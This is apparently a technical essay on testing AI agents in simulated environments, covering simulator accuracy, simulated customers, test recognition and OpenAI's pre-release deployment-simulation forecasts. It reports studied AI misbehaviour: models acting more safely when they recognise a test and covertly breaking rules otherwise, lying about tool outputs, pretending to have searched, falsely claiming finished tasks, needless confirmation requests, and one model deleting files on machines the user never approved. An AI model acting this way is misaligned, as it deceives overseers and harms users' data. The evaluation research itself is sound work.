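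Statisticians express this loss as an effective sample size. Suppose a tester has $W$ worlds with $m$ observations each, and any two observations from the same world have correlation $\rho$. The average over all of them is then only as precise as an average over

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{Wm}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent observations. With one world, 4,000 actions and a correlation of only 0.05, this is about 20. Extending the run barely helps, because one world can never supply more than $1/\rho$ effective observations. The tester can't estimate $\rho$ from a single world either, since that requires seeing how much worlds differ from each other.

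The formula also applies to branches. Suppose a tester runs the shop agent to week seven in five separate shops and continues each from there 20 times. If the correlation between branches of the same history is 0.5, the 100 branches carry less information than ten independent runs. They are still useful for studying what happens after the disk warning, but only in those five shops.

For an outcome of the whole run, such as the death of a population, each world provides one observation. If one Claude world survives and one Grok world dies, the difference could be due to the models or to chance. More worlds make chance less plausible. Suppose a tester runs $k$ worlds with each of two models, half of all the worlds collapse, and the model makes no difference. The probability that all the collapses happen to fall on the same model is

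$$\frac{2}{\binom{2k}{k}},$$

which is 100% for one world each, 10% for three and 3% for four. So even a perfect split needs at least four worlds per model to meet the usual 5% standard. Comparing five populations with each other involves ten pairs, and a cautious tester would then require 0.5% for each pair. That takes six worlds per population, or 30 in total.

Most differences are less clear-cut. If one model collapses in 60% of its runs and another in 20%, the tester needs about 23 runs of each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At the prices Andon Labs reports for Vending-Bench 2, 23 runs cost about $2,400 with GPT-6 Sol and $18,600 with GPT-6 Astra. The published averages are each based on five or six runs.

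The worlds should also differ in more than their random numbers. In the mixed town, each role belonged to one model, so the effects of role and model are hard to separate. Researchers could rotate the models through the roles and vary the starting credits, the wording of the prompt and the price of energy. If the Grok population died under all these conditions, the model would be a much better explanation for the deaths than it is now. With 30 such worlds, researchers could also test the early-warning claim properly by choosing a predictor on 20 of them and fixing it before looking at how the other ten ended.

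## Measured differences between simulators and reality

Running thirty simulated worlds gives a more precise estimate than running one, but if the same simulator runs all of them, they share its errors. The theoretical bound on those errors is little help because it allows almost any result when a simulator is often wrong. Researchers have therefore begun to measure the errors directly by comparing simulators with real software, real people and each other.

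A simulator needs less accuracy to choose between agents than to estimate their failure rates, as the theory showed. For example, a simulator that doubles every agent's failure rate gives the wrong rates but still ranks the agents correctly.

### Emulated tools

Testing agents with emulated tools began with ToolEmu (2023). If a tool also exists as a program, the emulation can be checked by sending the same call to both and comparing the results. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) did this with 400 tool calls from 167 small software environments, such as a system for managing investment funds.

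A program had recorded the environment's data before and after each tool call, along with the tool's reply. The researchers gave a language model the data from before the call, the call itself and the tool's code, and asked it to predict the reply and list every change to the data. Emulating a tool in an agent test is often harder, because the emulator may see only a description of the tool and have to infer the current data from the conversation.

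The seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, correctly predicted the resulting data for 99% to 100% of the calls that changed nothing, but for only 10% to 23% of the calls that changed something, or 19% to 25% with reasoning switched on. The table comes from a larger follow-up set, with 100 calls for each number of changes.

| Changes made by the call | Resulting data correct (worst to best model) |
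|---|---|
| 0 | 98% to 100% |
| 1 | 53% to 81% |
| 2 | 22% to 39% |
| 3 | 0% to 30% |
| 5 | 1% to 6% |
| 7 | 6% to 24% |
| 12 | 0% to 10% |

Accuracy recovers a little at seven changes, probably because some of those calls repeat the same change, such as blocking consecutive dates in a calendar.

The scoring was strict, and some of the errors would do no harm in an agent test. For example, one log-in check changed five values, including the exact time of the check. No model got the time right, though one was off by only 34 seconds. Such values, which nobody can know without running the program, occurred in 23% to 28% of the failures on calls with three or more changes. Even if all those failures counted as correct, the models would have been right on only about 30% to 42% of these calls.

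Other errors would derail a test. One call added three wildlife sightings to a database. Three models rejected the sightings because of "invalid" latitudes such as 38.75, which is valid. A fourth rejected them as duplicates made within a minute of each other, although they were more than eleven days apart. In another case, DeepSeek-V3.2 rejected a call to mark a task as completed because it was "already completed", although the data in its prompt listed the task as in progress.

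Simulators often gave a correct reply but got the resulting data wrong. Unlike a wrong refusal, this error is invisible to the agent. On the benchmark's calls with five changes, GLM-5 wrote exactly the right reply 90% of the time but got the resulting data right only 2% of the time, so in at least 88% of those calls the agent would have had no sign that anything was wrong.

In the shop, a refund might change the order's status, the payment record, the stock count and a log. Suppose the emulator confirms a refund but doesn't update the order's status. Two days later the agent finds the order still marked as needing a refund and pays the customer again, and the test counts this as the agent's mistake. The opposite error, in which deleted orders reappear, is more dangerous because it hides a real failure.

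The operator can avoid most of this by keeping the order database as a real program and emulating only services whose replies don't change the shop's data. If that isn't possible, the operator can replay a sample of calls through the real software and compare the results. By the rule of three, 300 matching calls show that the emulator gets fewer than 1% of such calls wrong. A ten-week run with 300 data-changing calls could still contain up to three errors on average.

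Liu and colleagues also trained a small model for this kind of prediction. It got 45.3% of the 400 calls right, compared with 42.3% for the best large model without reasoning, but was still almost always wrong on calls with five changes. They did not run agents inside the simulators, so their results don't show how much such errors distort an agent's failure rate, or whether the errors change which agent looks best.

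### The same agents in three simulators

In *OCCUBENCH*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran agents but compared the simulators with each other instead of with real software. Their 382 tasks come from 100 kinds of professional work, such as emergency triage and customs processing, where testers seldom have access to the real systems. A language model emulates all the tools and keeps track of the situation using only the conversation. Eight agents attempted the tasks with each of three models as the simulator. The table gives the share of tasks each agent completed.

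| Agent | Gemini 3 Flash as simulator | Qwen 3.5 Plus as simulator | GPT-5.2 as simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 79.6% | 74.3% | 42.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.3% | 68.6% | 28.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 66.2% | 33.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 69.9% | 61.8% | 28.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 69.6% | 65.2% | 29.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 64.1% | 52.4% | 23.0% |
| GLM-5 | 62.6% | 64.1% | 23.6% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 53.9% | 54.7% | 25.4% |

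The Gemini and Qwen simulators agreed on the better agent in 24 of the 28 possible pairs of the eight agents. Two unrelated rankings would agree on about 14. In one of the four disagreements, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.7 were ten points apart in the Gemini simulator and two points apart, in the reverse order, in the Qwen simulator. The researchers attribute all four disagreements to small gaps between mid-ranked models, which doesn't quite fit this pair because of the ten-point gap.

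GPT-5.2 was the best agent but by far the worst simulator. Hu and colleagues describe three tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 passed when Gemini was the simulator but failed when GPT-5.2 was. In an emergency department, GPT-5.2 added two empty rooms that were not in the scenario, and the agent put a patient in one of them instead of the room it had been told to use. In a support centre, GPT-5.2 left the only suitable specialist off the staff list, so the agent could not assign the ticket correctly. In a shop, GPT-5.2 refused a return because the 30-day window had expired.

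The last case is debatable because the simulator had given the agent a delivery date in 2023 and a 30-day window, so a real returns system might well have refused too. The scenario should have specified the current date.

The low scores with GPT-5.2 may also be partly due to how the researchers chose the tasks. They built the tasks with Gemini 3 Flash as the simulator and removed those that no agent could solve with it. They did not do the same for the other two simulators, so some tasks may be impossible with those.

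Scores alone don't reveal faults like these, because either the agent or the simulator can cause a low score. Even a simulator made of ordinary code can have a fault that produces no error message, such as the camera delay in Joy's robot experiment, which was identical at all three settings. This is another reason to read transcripts, including those of successful runs. If testers find a fault, they have to discard or repeat every run it could have affected, including those with welcome results.

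The OccuBench results are good evidence that agents' rankings can hold when the simulator changes. Even with GPT-5.2 as the simulator, 21 of the 28 pairs of agents kept their order and one pair tied. Every agent's score fell by between 28.5 and 44 points, but a drop that all agents share doesn't affect their order. Failure rates, however, depend on the simulator. The best agent failed 20% of the tasks in one simulator and 58% in another. Nobody compared either simulator with a real workplace, so neither figure can serve as a prediction of the failure rate there. The two simulators that agree may also share errors that real software would not make.

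### Simulated customers

Two research groups have compared simulated users with people, both using τ-bench, a test in which an agent handles customer service for a shop or an airline. A language model normally plays the customer, who has a goal and some personal details. The agent has a database and a set of policies. A program then compares the final database with the expected one.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) first changed only the model that played the customer. The agent, GPT-4o, succeeded in 67.0% of 115 shop tasks with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi K2 Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The nine-point range can't be due to the agent. The newer models may have seen the tasks during training, which could also have made them easier customers.

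People from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria then played the customer in 18 of the tasks. These included three tasks at each of six levels of difficulty, defined by how many of five simulated runs had succeeded, from zero to five. The simulated success rate on the 18 tasks was therefore 50%. The success rate with American participants was 45.2%.

That small gap hides larger errors in both directions. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of the American participants on tasks where it never succeeded in simulation, but with only 39.0% on tasks where it succeeded in 60% of simulated runs. The absolute error averaged 15 percentage points across the six levels of simulated success.

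Part of the error on the hardest tasks may come from how the tasks were selected. A task with a true success rate of 30% has a 17% chance of failing five times in a row, and the researchers would have classed it as impossible if it did. Selection can't easily explain the error on the moderate tasks. The average task in the full set succeeded about 68% of the time, so any tasks placed at the 60% level by chance would probably have a true rate above 60%, not below it.

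*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer agent, GPT-5.2, on all 165 shop and airline tasks. A group of 451 people played the customer, covering each task three times in total, and the tasks were then repeated with 31 different models in that role. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models, reaching up to 77.8%. It therefore failed 36% of the time with people but 22% with the most favourable model, so an operator who relied on that model would miss about four in ten failures.

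### Why simulated customers are too easy

The table compares GPT-4o in the role of the customer with the people who did the same tasks.

| Share of the customer's messages | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 1.0% | 29.0% |
| Contains a polite phrase | 49.0% | 15.3% |
| Expresses uncertainty | 14.6% | 7.3% |
| Suggests another way to proceed | 19.1% | 8.4% |

In one task, a customer wanted to return an air purifier, and the agent asked for a name and postcode, plus the order number if the customer had it. The human participant wrote "Daiki Johnson 80273" and needed eight turns to finish. GPT-4o, simulating the customer, gave the same details in a full sentence, added that it unfortunately couldn't remember the order number, and finished in three turns. In an airline task where the agent had found the wrong booking, the participant wrote "Wrong reservation" twice. GPT-4o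 apologised and offered the agent something else to do.

Several things make a model an easy customer to serve. Its instructions set out every relevant fact clearly, and it can reread them before each message. It doesn't mislay a receipt, lose patience or answer from a phone while doing something else. Developers have also trained it to be helpful and polite in the role of the assistant. Some models even switched to that role during the simulation and introduced themselves as customer service agents.

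Replacing real customers with simulated ones changes the kind of failure a test reveals. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 49% of the failures with simulated customers but only 24% of those with people. With people, the customer was usually at fault, for example by misunderstanding the instructions or doing only part of what was asked. A developer who sees only simulated failures will work on the agent's tool calls, though teaching the agent to notice a confused customer may be more useful.

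Tests can also miss a rare failure completely if the simulated customers lack a style of message that real people use. Suppose the shop agent asks two questions at once, whether to send a replacement and whether to delete the old test orders, and the customer answers "yes". A simulated customer like GPT-4o sends replies of three words or fewer about a twenty-ninth as often as real people do, so a failure that needs such a reply has far fewer chances to occur. An operator has to compare the simulated customers with people to discover this, and can then give short replies more weight or ask for more of them.

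Better models don't reliably simulate customers more realistically. Zhou and colleagues combined the different kinds of resemblance to people into an index from 0 to 100. One group of people scored 92.7 when compared with another, while the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Four models that other researchers had trained specially to imitate users or people did not close the gap. The agent succeeded less often with these four models than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty in following complicated instructions, so a low success rate does not prove that a simulated customer is realistic.

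Asking the model to behave more like a person is not enough either. In a trial on 50 tasks, the researchers told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people, and the agent's success rates moved further from those it had with people. Seshadri and colleagues had somewhat better results from asking the model to be less polite, which reduced the error for some groups of participants.

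GPT-4o succeeded with 50.6% of the American participants who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% of those who spoke African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the gap was wider, at 52.1% and 33.4%. No single simulated customer can match both groups, so the operator has to know who the customers are as well as how they write. For stratified sampling, the operator also has to know the kinds of shop.

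Even the human results only approximate how an agent would perform with real customers. The participants were paid to act out a task, and Zhou and colleagues used a judge model to remove conversations in which people had not played their part properly. A real shop can't remove its careless customers, so its agent might score below 63.6%.

The definition of success is uncertain too. Participants judged that the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that the program marked as failures, and that it had failed or only partially succeeded in a third of those marked as successes. Sometimes the participant is the better judge, for example when a problem has two acceptable solutions and the program recognises only one. But a customer may also be satisfied without noticing that the agent has written the wrong amount into the database.

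Both groups tested only one agent with real people. Zhou and colleagues also tried a second agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro, but only with simulated customers. They found that the simulators kept roughly the same order of realism with both agents, but this doesn't show whether agents would rank the same way in simulation and with real customers. For example, one agent might fail 20% of the time with talkative simulated customers and 40% with terse real ones, while another fails 25% and 30% of the time. The simulation would favour the first agent even though the shop would be better off with the second.

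Zhou and colleagues suggest that testers compare many agents in simulation, then have people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks and report whether the agents' ranking stays the same.

### A week in an office

A τ-bench conversation lasts a few minutes, but the shop's simulated customers and staff would have to stay realistic for ten weeks, with busy and quiet days and habits of their own. *Measuring the Behavioral Fidelity of Long-Horizon Human Activity Simulations* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated working days with real ones.

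The researchers recorded a four-room office with 11 cameras for 43 hours over one working week. They labelled what each person was doing, using six labels such as using a computer, having a conversation and being out of the room. Five of the 55 people who appeared were there often enough to analyse, on about four days each. The researchers then had language models simulate those five people for eight hours in a virtual copy of the office.

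The six methods tested fall into two groups. In four, the model chose each activity itself, based on a description of the person, examples of that person's real days, or only a name and pronouns. The other two used statistics from the recordings on which activity usually followed which, what the person did at different times of day, and how long each activity lasted. One of these also let the model suggest activities.

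| | Real days | Model chooses | With statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes of activity per day | 27 | 12 to 16 | 59 to 65 |
| Variation between one person's days | 0.097 | 0.043 to 0.064 | 0.018 to 0.026 |
| Difference from real use of time | – | 0.19 to 0.24 | 0.010 |

The last two rows use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures the difference between two distributions and is zero when they are identical. With statistics, the simulated people divided their time among the activities almost exactly as the real ones did, as expected, because the statistics came from the same recordings. But they switched activity more than twice as often as the real people. When the model chose without statistics, they switched only about half as often as the real people.

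Every method made a person's days too similar to each other. The method that used statistics alone best matched the average use of time, but it made the days most alike. This is the most troubling result for someone looking for rare failures, because a failure often needs an unusual day, such as one when the manager is away, the disk fills up and three customers complain at once. If ten simulated weeks consist of 70 variations on a typical day, a long run contains far fewer such combinations than its length suggests, and simulating more weeks will hardly help.

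The errors were also smaller when the researchers compared averages over all five people than when they compared each person with their own simulation. A simulator can thus match an office's averages while being wrong about each person in it. If the shop's operator checks only the average number of messages per customer, they would not notice that the simulation lacks the one customer who writes forty times in a night.

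Cheng and colleagues studied five people in one office, so these errors may be larger or smaller elsewhere. They simulated people at work rather than AI agents, so the results apply to the environment an agent would be tested in.

### What the comparisons support

| Study | Compared with | Ranking of agents | Failure rates of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Real programs | Not tested | Not tested |
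| Hu and colleagues | Other simulators | Same order in 24 of 28 pairs for the two better simulators | Strongly dependent on the simulator |
| Seshadri and colleagues | People, 18 tasks | Not tested | Too low on moderate tasks, too high on the hardest |
| Zhou and colleagues | People, 165 tasks | Not tested | Too low with most simulated customers |
| Cheng and colleagues | Recordings of five people | Not tested | Not tested |

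The only direct evidence on rankings thus comes from comparing simulators with each other. If a simulator's success rates can be wrong by 14 points, as in the comparison with 451 people, the theory guarantees that the agent with the best simulated score is the best only if its true success rate is more than 28 points above the next agent's. Even the best and worst of the eight agents in OccuBench were only 26 points apart. Rankings are more reliable than this in practice when a simulator's errors affect all agents alike, but the operator can't assume that they do.

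These studies also measure common failures. When an agent fails to complete a third of its conversations, there are plenty of failures to compare, and 495 conversations with people were enough to reveal an error of 14 points. A failure that happens once in 100,000 runs would almost certainly not appear in those 495 conversations. The human studies can show that the simulated customers are too easy, and in which ways, but they can't provide a correction factor for how often the agent deletes the order records, because that rate may depend on a type of customer or tool error that hardly affects the average.

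### When the agent recognises the test

A simulator could give the right reply every time and still not look real. Its customers might all have names that sound invented, or its ten-year-old shop might have only forty orders. An agent that notices this may conclude that it is in a test and act differently than it would in a real shop. Comparing the simulator's replies with real software's would not reveal the problem, because the error is in the agent's behaviour.

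*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models could tell tests from real use, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Given one random test and one random real transcript, it would rate the test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time. A group of people scored 0.92. Both the models and the people recognised tests more easily when the transcript showed an agent at work than when it showed a chat.

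These models are more than a year old, and newer ones may be better at it. On the other hand, the researchers asked the models directly, while an agent processing refunds may never consider the question.

Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the agent does. Comparing runs in which the agent mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't can't isolate this effect, because strange scenarios make agents more likely to become suspicious and may also affect their behaviour for other reasons. A better experiment keeps the scenario fixed and changes only the agent's belief. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) did this in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* by intervening in the written reasoning of OpenAI models. The models took fewer covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, when their reasoning described the situation as a test, and more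 when it did not, so a recognisable test makes a model look safer than it is for this kind of behaviour.

Claude Fable 5.2's low score in Vending-Bench 2 suggests that recognising a simulation can lower a model's measured ability as well as its measured risk, but this is a single case without a controlled comparison.

The possible size of the error follows from a simple average. If the agent recognises the test in a share $r$ of runs, and fails with probability $p_{\text{aware}}$ in those and $p_{\text{unaware}}$ in the others, then the test measures

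$$p_{\text{test}} = r\,p_{\text{aware}} + (1-r)\,p_{\text{unaware}}.$$

Suppose the agent never fails when it recognises a test, and never mistakes a real shop for a test. If it recognises 90% of the tests, the measured failure rate is a tenth of the true one. Only 30,000 of the vendor's 300,000 clean runs then provide any evidence, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000.

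The vendor can't fix this by discarding the runs in which the agent voices suspicion, because some agents may be suspicious without writing it down. A sudden disk warning is also the kind of event that looks planted, so the remaining runs would contain too few of the scenarios that matter most.

How much this affects the shop depends on why the agent would delete the orders. If it accidentally writes too broad a filter, it will probably make the same mistake in a test, although it might check the command once more if it suspects it is being tested. If it knowingly breaks a rule against deleting data because that is the quickest way to free up space, it may well refrain when it thinks someone is watching. The results of Schoen and colleagues apply much more to the second case.

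Testers can try to make scenarios harder to recognise as tests, as Anthropic did with the realism measures in Petri 2.0. The shop's operator could copy the structure of real databases, including their duplicates and half-finished entries, and have simulated customers write short, careless messages like those of real customers. Deployment simulation goes further by starting from real conversations, though later tool replies may still reveal that the scenario is a test.

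The operator needs the agent to be as likely to suspect it is being tested in the simulation as in the real job. This is a better target than perfect realism because agents can mistake real situations for tests, and real shops have odd customers and disks that fill up at the worst moment. To check this, the operator can give a model a mixture of simulated and real runs and see whether it rates the simulated ones as more likely to be tests. OpenAI has made a similar comparison for deployment simulation.

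## Predictions made in simulation and checked in the real world

A developer can check a simulated failure rate most directly by recording it before release and counting the real failures afterwards. OpenAI did this in 2026 with deployment simulation, which uses an unreleased model to regenerate the next response in recorded real conversations. The forecasts are mostly about single responses in ChatGPT, rather than long-run behaviour such as an agent's ten weeks in a shop. But they cover behaviour as rare as a few cases in 100,000 responses, which is much rarer than the comparisons with human customers could measure.

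### The five steps

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes a procedure for predicting, before a model is released, how it will behave. For example, OpenAI could use it to predict how GPT-5.4 will behave while people are still using GPT-5.2.

1. Pick user messages at random from recent GPT-5.2 conversations. Keep each conversation up to and including that message, and discard the rest. The part that remains is called the prefix.
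2. Have GPT-5.4 write the next response to each prefix.
3. Run an automated audit that looks for kinds of misbehaviour nobody was tracking.
4. For each kind of misbehaviour, fix the instructions of a grading model. The share of responses that it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same graders to real GPT-5.4 conversations and compare the rates.

Because step 1 draws at random, each situation appears in the sample about as often as it did in real use. Nobody has to estimate how common each one is, which is the hardest part of choosing scenarios. The method also needs no simulated user, since it stops after one response. The researchers tried continuing for several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement.

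$r(X \to Y)$ is the rate of a misbehaviour when model $X$ continues conversations recorded with model $Y$, and $r(X)$ is the misbehaviour's real rate after $X$ is released. The forecast for GPT-5.4 is therefore $r(5.4 \to 5.2)$.

### What OpenAI forecast, and when

The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All came from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The sample left out business customers, conversations with attached files, and software that uses the models through OpenAI's API, which would include an agent like the one in the shop.

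The graders looked for 20 kinds of behaviour. Eleven involved disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's output.

The researchers made only the GPT-5.4 forecasts without knowing the outcomes. They made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect. They registered a first set of GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, then made the simulation more realistic and registered a second set on 20 April. The model was already in use by then, but nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day. They describe the first set as registered before release, but their measurement window opened on 12 March, seven days after release, which implies a release on 5 March. This discrepancy doesn't affect the comparison, because the team had not seen the outcomes when it registered either set.

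After seeing the results, the researchers found and corrected two mistakes. One had made a rival method look worse than it was. The other, a copying error, had favoured the simulation by putting GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 responses instead of 268.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The easiest thing to forecast is whether a behaviour will become more or less common. OpenAI usually tests this with challenging prompts, which are real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. These prompts cover nine of the disallowed-content categories. In those categories, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases across three releases. The simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of these cases (92%), compared with seven (54%) for the challenging prompts.

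In five of the 13 cases, the simulation was right and the challenging prompts were wrong. The reverse never happened. Thirteen cases is a small sample, but if the two methods were equally good, a split this lopsided would occur about 6% of the time. Three of the five cases were about extremist content, where the challenging prompts had produced no failures from any of the models and so could not show a change. For the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right eight times and the challenging prompts nine times, which is about as often as random guessing would be right.

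The predicted rates were usually not far off. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median error across all releases was a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would be 15 or 6.7. The table shows some of the GPT-5.4 results, in cases per 100,000 responses.

| Behaviour | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
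|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Hate | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The forecasts in the first three rows are impressive. A developer who assumed that GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 would lie about their tools equally often would have been wrong by a factor of three, while the simulation was off by 4%. The worst forecast, in the last row, was for calculator hacking, which means using the browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The simulation predicted that this would nearly disappear, but it became three times as common, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 21. Chance can't explain this error, because the predicted rate of 1.7 per 100,000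 corresponds to about three cases in 200,000 conversations, and three cases are compatible with a true rate of at most about 4.4 per 100,000.

The researchers had predicted that the simulation would beat the simplest possible forecast, which is that every rate stays the same. The simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, and the test did not support the prediction ($p = 0.66$). The score measures how probable a forecast made the observed counts, so common behaviours dominate it. The simulation did worse on fabricated facts but nearly made up for this on lying about tools, and calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining deficit. In the published GPT-5.4 figures, the median error is a factor of about 1.5 for both forecasts.

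The simulation's prediction was closer than an assumption of no change in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of about 1.5 or more. The researchers cite this in defence of the method, but the comparison is biased in its favour. It includes only categories where the assumption of no change was wrong by at least that factor, and nobody knows before release which categories these will be.

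A developer has to start from the forecast. For eight categories, the forecast differed from GPT-5.2's real rate by a factor of at least 1.5. In four of them, the real rate then changed by at least that factor in the predicted direction, and in a fifth category it changed in the predicted direction by less. In the other three, the behaviour became more common although the forecast was a decrease. A forecast of a large change was therefore worth investigating, but an operator could not have relied on a forecast of a large improvement.

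The simulation also estimated the rates better than the challenging prompts did in six of nine categories ($p = 0.047$). The researchers don't treat this as confirmed, because they corrected the comparison method after seeing the outcomes.

### Finding behaviour that nobody was tracking

Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1. According to a retrospective run, the audit in step 3 would have found it before release. It was the only significant new kind of misbehaviour the researchers knew of in ChatGPT over the period. An audit of the real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kinds of misbehaviour.

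The researchers calculated how strong this negative result is. A behaviour that occurs in 0.003% of responses would appear about 20 times in 700,000 conversations, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. If the audit always notices a behaviour that occurs at least ten times, and there are at most ten new kinds of behaviour, the chance of missing any that is this common is at most 5%. The weak point is the assumption about the audit, because the evidence for it comes from one fairly common behaviour that the researchers already knew about.

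### Changed conversations or an unrealistic environment

A forecast can go wrong because people talk to the new model differently, or because the simulation doesn't run the model as the real product does. Once GPT-5.4 was in use, the researchers could separate these two errors by having it continue its own recorded conversations. The ratio of the forecast to the real rate is then the product of two ratios:

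$$\frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4)} \;=\; \frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4\to5.4)} \;\times\; \frac{r(5.4\to5.4)}{r(5.4)}.$$

In the first ratio on the right, the model and the simulation are the same and only the conversations differ. In the second, the conversations come from the same model and only the environment differs. The two errors can offset each other, for example if the new conversations double a rate and the simulation halves it.

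Most of the largest errors came from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight in the calculator hacking error. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference, since fixed, between the software that ran the model in the simulation and the software behind ChatGPT. This is good news for the method, because a developer can fix its own software more easily than it can deal with changes in what people ask, which it doesn't control.

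The choice of conversations still matters, because the rate of a typical misbehaviour varied more from week to week while a single model was in use than it did between one model and the next. Updates to the model's standing instructions caused some of that variation. The researchers had drawn conversation prefixes from a long period, and concluded that drawing them from the most recent weeks might have been better.

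In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) applied these lessons by comparing two simulations, one in which GPT-5.6 Sol continues GPT-5.5's conversations and one in which GPT-5.5 continues its own. If the environment halves both rates, their ratio is still correct. The harassment category shows why this helps. The simulation put GPT-5.2's rate at 37.6 per 100,000 and GPT-5.4's at 36.5, so it predicted almost no change. The real rate rose slightly, from 56 to 63. Comparing the forecast for GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.2's real rate would have wrongly suggested a large improvement.

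A developer can also run the second simulation before release to see how realistic the environment is. For GPT-5.5, the simulated and real rates differed by a median factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. Several of the errors for misaligned behaviour were too large to be due to chance.

For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI predicted about the same amount of disallowed content overall, with 40% more sexual content and 30% fewer false claims of having finished a task. OpenAI called a change significant if there was less than a 10% chance of it arising by luck, and did not correct for testing many categories. With 20 categories, about two would appear significant even if nothing had changed.

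OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the simulation too much. So GPT-5.4 is the only release discussed here for which the team finalized its forecasts before seeing the outcomes and scored them afterwards. Developers will keep improving their simulators, so they need to save a working copy of each version until they have scored its forecasts.

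### Extending the method to coding agents

An agent that writes code may make hundreds of tool calls in one run, many of which read or change files and services outside the conversation. These are hard to recreate as they were, and letting an unreleased model act on the live ones could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore had a second language model emulate the tools. GPT-5.5 redid the last turn of about 120,000 recorded runs in which OpenAI employees had worked with GPT-5.4 in Codex, the company's coding agent.

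They gave the emulator four aids:

- The original run. If the new model makes the same call as the old one, it gets the same reply, including any temporary outage. This helps less when the new model takes a very different path.
- A copy of the code as it stood at that moment, in a sealed container. The emulator can execute commands there if they need nothing from outside.
- A searchable database of tool calls and replies from other conversations, which shows what a particular tool's output looks like.
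- Read-only access to network services, so that the emulator can look up what a request would probably have returned.

To measure realism, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 the start of a run with two endings, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. Without the aids, it picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time. With all four aids, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Each aid also helped on its own.

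### Why passing as real does not prove the failure rate

A simulation could pass this test and still be useless for predicting a rare failure. Suppose real runs end in a destructive deletion once in 1,000 times, and simulated runs are identical except that they never do. A perfect judge would recognise the real run whenever it contained a deletion and guess in the other 999 cases. The judge would therefore mistake the simulated run for the real one 49.95% of the time, instead of the 50% expected from guessing alone. Detecting a difference that small would take about 4 million comparisons.

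The judge may also miss important errors, such as the wrong data that emulators often store while returning a correct reply. A different judge may notice more. When OpenAI repeated the test for GPT-5.6 Sol and used that model as the judge, the judge picked the simulated runs only 42% of the time.

Comparing the failure rates themselves gives better evidence. When GPT-5.4 redid its own recorded Codex runs, OpenAI described the rates of misaligned behaviour as "just about, within error bars" of the real ones. This check is less precise when there are fewer failures, so it supports the forecasts for common misbehaviour much more than those for rare disasters.

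A later forecast matched what happened inside OpenAI. In simulation, GPT-5.6 Sol was more likely than GPT-5.5 to take actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. OpenAI then monitored its own staff's use and found increases of similar size. In one case from real use, a user had approved deleting three virtual machines. The model couldn't find them, so it chose three others without asking and deleted working files there, some of which may have contained unsaved work. This is close to what the shop's operator fears. The match is somewhat weaker evidence than the GPT-5.4 forecasts because some of the recorded runs came from an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol itself.

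By September the direction had reversed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, in a simulation on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Whether Astra is also half as likely to misbehave when customers use it depends on how much their work resembles that of OpenAI's staff.

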